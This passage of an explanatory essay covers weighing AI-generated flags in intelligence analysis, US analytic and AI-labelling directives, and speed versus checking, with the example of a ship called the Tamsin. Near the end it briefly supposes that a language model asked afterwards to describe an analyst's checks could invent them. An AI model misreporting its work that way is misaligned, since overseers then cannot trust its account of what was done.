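| Action | Cost if the flag is false | Cost of not acting if it is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Ask inspectors at port C to open the crates | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
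| Board the ship at sea | 50 | 1 | 98% |

A flag with a 0.9 per cent chance of being right therefore merits reading but not boarding.

Not acting on a true flag costs 200 in one row and 1 in another because the cost depends on what can still happen afterwards. If nobody reads the file, the shipment will probably get through, but if nobody boards the ship, inspectors can still open the crates on Thursday. If the ship were bound for a port where no friendly inspector could reach it, the cost of not boarding might be 450 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to 10 per cent. The best estimate for the Tamsin would still be below that threshold, but the top of its range would be well above it.

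A probability of 8 per cent is enough to request an inspection in port, but the bottom of the range is too low. With three days left, the analyst holds the flag and asks for the invoice by Wednesday. Suppose 60 per cent of innocent shipments would have an invoice with the part numbers of a cream separator, and 2 per cent of guilty ones would have a forged version. Such an invoice would divide the odds by 30, reducing the probability to 0.3 per cent, and the analyst could drop the flag. An invoice with a suspicious specification, 100 times more likely for a guilty shipment than for an innocent one, would raise the probability to 90 per cent, which is a strong case for an inspection in port but still not for boarding at sea. If no invoice arrives by Wednesday, the analyst reports the finding to the officials who can arrange an inspection.

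The formula assumes that there is time to act on every flag above the threshold, but reading one file often means leaving another unread. When time is short, the analyst should start with the most probable and most serious flags. The formula also leaves out the harm that can come from acting on a true flag. A boarding party can come under fire whatever is in the crates, and if that expected harm is greater than the harm from waiting, boarding is not justified, however probable the flag is.

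### Who sets the costs

An analyst can estimate how long a file takes to read, but weighing the harm of a mistaken boarding, which could kill sailors or lead to a clash between two navies, requires a judgement about values. Commanders and elected officials, who have to answer for the result, should make that judgement.

*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name William Martin, offers a useful way to think about this division. It describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers can't attend another country's policy meetings or watch its missiles themselves, so they delegate their senses and their "sense-making" to an intelligence service to reduce their uncertainty and give them an advantage.

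On that description, decision-makers delegate finding out what is on the ship, but they still choose which risks to run. An analyst who hands the sense-making to a chatbot is therefore delegating it again, which the decision-maker did not choose and may not know about.

Judging probabilities separately from consequences also protects the analysis from the analyst's policy preferences. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in which ODNI sets the analytic standards, forbids analysts to let such preferences influence their judgements. An analyst who thinks a boarding would be reckless should not write "very unlikely" to prevent it. If the evidence supports "likely", the analyst should report that and let the commander weigh the danger.

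A software setting can also determine how much each kind of mistake counts, without anyone noticing. A tool that flags every case with a calibrated probability above 50 per cent treats false alarms and missed cases as equally bad. An agency that keeps the maker's default setting accepts the maker's judgment of how bad each mistake is.

It is better for officials to agree on the costs of common actions before a flag appears, because someone who already wants to board can usually find costs that justify it. They don't have to agree exactly. If one official puts the cost of a mistaken boarding at 50 and another at 500, the threshold moves only from 98 to 99.8 per cent, and neither would board the Tamsin. But if one puts the cost of a needless port inspection at 1 and another at 5, the threshold moves from 4.8 to 20 per cent. They would disagree about whether to inspect, and someone senior to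 both has to decide.

### What a short deadline can cut

Directive 203 requires analysts to deliver their work in time for readers to act on it, and lets them adjust how they apply its standards to the time available. A deadline can make waiting more harmful, which can justify acting on a less certain flag, but it doesn't make the flag more likely to be right.

Some steps can be much shorter. The agency can prepare the record of earlier flags in advance, so looking it up takes seconds. An exact probability is often unnecessary. For example, if one flag in 100 of this kind is right and the threshold is 98 per cent, a single weak report will not raise the probability to the threshold. The list of innocent explanations can be cut to the most common one, with the evidence that would test it.

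The analyst can skip reading the query if the claim concerns one ship and they open that ship's records, which will show whether the claim holds. If the finding is a count, or a statement that no ship did something, the query is most of the evidence and somebody has to read it.

Even under a tight deadline, an analyst should write the testable sentence, open the originals behind the main claim, and count the independent sources. In the Tamsin's case, these steps might take 20 minutes. They show that two of the three reports add nothing and that no source has described the parts as nuclear equipment. No one took a closer look at the false report on the Chinese ship until aircraft were already in the air.

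If there isn't time even for these three, the analyst can pass on the original record with a warning that nobody has checked the machine's interpretation of it. Recipients will treat the record more cautiously than they would a finished report.

### Standards for analysis and sources

According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024), the American standards grew out of the intelligence reform law of 2004, which required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, free of political considerations and based on all available sources. Directive 203 turned these aims into five standards. The fifth consists of nine rules of tradecraft, the working methods of analysis.

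Several of the nine apply to a machine's flag. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, including how old the information is and whether an adversary may be trying to deceive the collector. They must explain what causes their uncertainty. They must also separate information from assumptions and judgements, and state any assumption on which the argument depends. For the Tamsin, the manifest entry is information, "the manifest describes the cargo correctly" is an assumption, and "the parts are probably industrial" is a judgement. The flag fits best under methods, since it is the output of a procedure whose error rate the reader needs to know.

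The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences, as here. Where appropriate, they should name evidence that would change their judgement. The directive also says they should not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The remaining rules cover relevance to the reader, clear argument, changes from earlier reports and the use of maps or charts.

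Each agency has to review its own reports against these standards. These reviews could show whether AI-assisted reports violate the standards more often than others, but only if reviewers know which reports used AI.

Directive 206 governs sourcing. Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, a guide to the directive, explains that reports carry numbered endnotes. An analyst must add one whenever a judgement, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a particular source, not only for quotations. Directive 203 also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, identifying the most important ones. For the Tamsin, such a summary would show that the claim depends on one manifest and one informant, which a note citing only the chatbot would leave out.

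Open-source work has a more specific rule. Federal News Network reports that on 2 December 2024 ODNI signed a new standard, ICS 206-01, for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI. Pangea Research says the standard fills a gap because Directives 203 and 206 do not cover how analysts should document their use of an AI tool. According to MeriTalk, the standard covers both generative systems and models that sort items into categories. It does not apply to a search that uses only secret reports.

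### Labelling AI-assisted reports

ICD 505, the intelligence agencies' AI directive, contains a broader labelling rule. Agencies must tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when the agencies' AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The directive also holds staff responsible for conclusions they reach with AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings.

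The rule has gaps. The directive exempts free public AI tools, and it covers only the intelligence agencies and other bodies formally designated as part of that community, so it may not have applied to the special operations command whose analyst sent out the false ship report. It is also debatable whether AI has "substantially influenced" a report if a person found the facts and a chatbot only put them into the standard format.

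The labelling rule was probably still in force in late 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. NSPM-11 rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and, according to ExecutiveGov, "associated guidance". ICD 505 relies on the 2024 memorandum for its rules on managing risk, but its labelling clause does not mention that memorandum. ODNI still listed ICD 505 among its directives in mid-July. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that NSPM-11 also orders new policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could change the labelling rule.

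Labels matter more as people do less of the writing. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report that the CIA produced entirely with AI. Without a label, a reader might not be able to tell that AI wrote it.

A bare "AI-assisted" label is not much help. Readers can't tell from it whether AI chose the sources or corrected the spelling, and they will probably stop noticing it once most reports carry it. A more useful label would list what the software did and what a person checked.

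### The same finding worded badly and well

A poor report on the Tamsin might read:

> Multiple reports indicate with high confidence that the Tamsin is carrying centrifuge parts, probably for a nuclear weapons programme.

"Multiple reports" counts the manifest twice. "High confidence" comes from the screen, not the sources. The sentence also mixes confidence with likelihood, which Directive 203 prohibits. The claim about the nuclear programme rests on three words that the partner agency added without evidence. The ship may well still be carrying centrifuge parts, so a reader who hurriedly checked only that fact would seem to have confirmed the whole sentence.

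A sound version of the same finding is longer:

> The Tamsin, due at port C on Thursday, is very unlikely (about 8 per cent) to be carrying parts made for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on few past cases and one informant's unconfirmed account of the buyer. The manifest, which we assume is accurate, lists 14 crates under a code that also covers ordinary industrial parts. Two other reports only repeat the manifest. The crates most likely hold industrial parts. An invoice with part numbers could change our judgement, and inspectors could open the crates on arrival. An AI tool flagged the ship and found the reports. An analyst read the originals and wrote this text.

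In a real report, numbered notes would identify the manifest and the three reports. A busy commander may read only the first sentence, so that sentence has to be safe to act on by itself. "Very unlikely" could lead a reader to ignore the finding, so the text mentions the inspection.

### Do the checks cost too much time?

Some officials and former analysts worry more about delay than about error. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, writes in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it.

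*Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, applies this concern to the analytic standards. It supports their core principles but warns that following them can become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". The standards date from when information was scarce and long written reports were the main product. By 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, and commanders can now buy analysis from private companies. The piece also cites the view of Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, that analysis is useless if it arrives too late.

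The objection is strongest when there are many flags. The software in the earlier example raised about 1,009 flags for 100,000 voyages. Checking each one for two hours would take one person about a year. The analyst should therefore spend a few minutes on most flags and stop as soon as the probability falls below the threshold for reading further.

The objection is much weaker for a single important flag. Suppose a search that took an analyst three working days (24 hours) now takes a minute, and the checks take two hours. The analyst still saves almost 22 hours. The checks would cancel that saving only if they took nearly as long as the old search.

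The losses from haste may also be harder to see than the gains. *Judgment Under Tempo*, another article in the CIA journal, argues that platforms that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. Its author, Edmondson, is a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence and offers this as a practitioner's argument, not a measurement. If the argument is right, an agency could record faster reports for months before it noticed any decline in their quality.

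Software could also do some of the work of documenting the checks. According to an article in The Cipher Brief on what should replace the traditional intelligence cycle, reports usually leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. The article argues that with well-designed AI tools, analysts could record each step quickly and pass on a searchable log. The log would have to come from the system's own record of queries run and documents opened, because a language model asked afterwards to describe the checks could invent them.

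Analysts can safely hand some of the checking to a language model, such as drafting a list of innocent explanations, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. But Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, counts choosing between those explanations among an analyst's central tasks, along with assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. Her claim that AI can't think rests partly on language models' output when asked whether they can reason, which is weak evidence either way. Even if that claim is wrong, the choice should stay with the analyst, who has to answer for the report and can do so only after reading the records it rests on.
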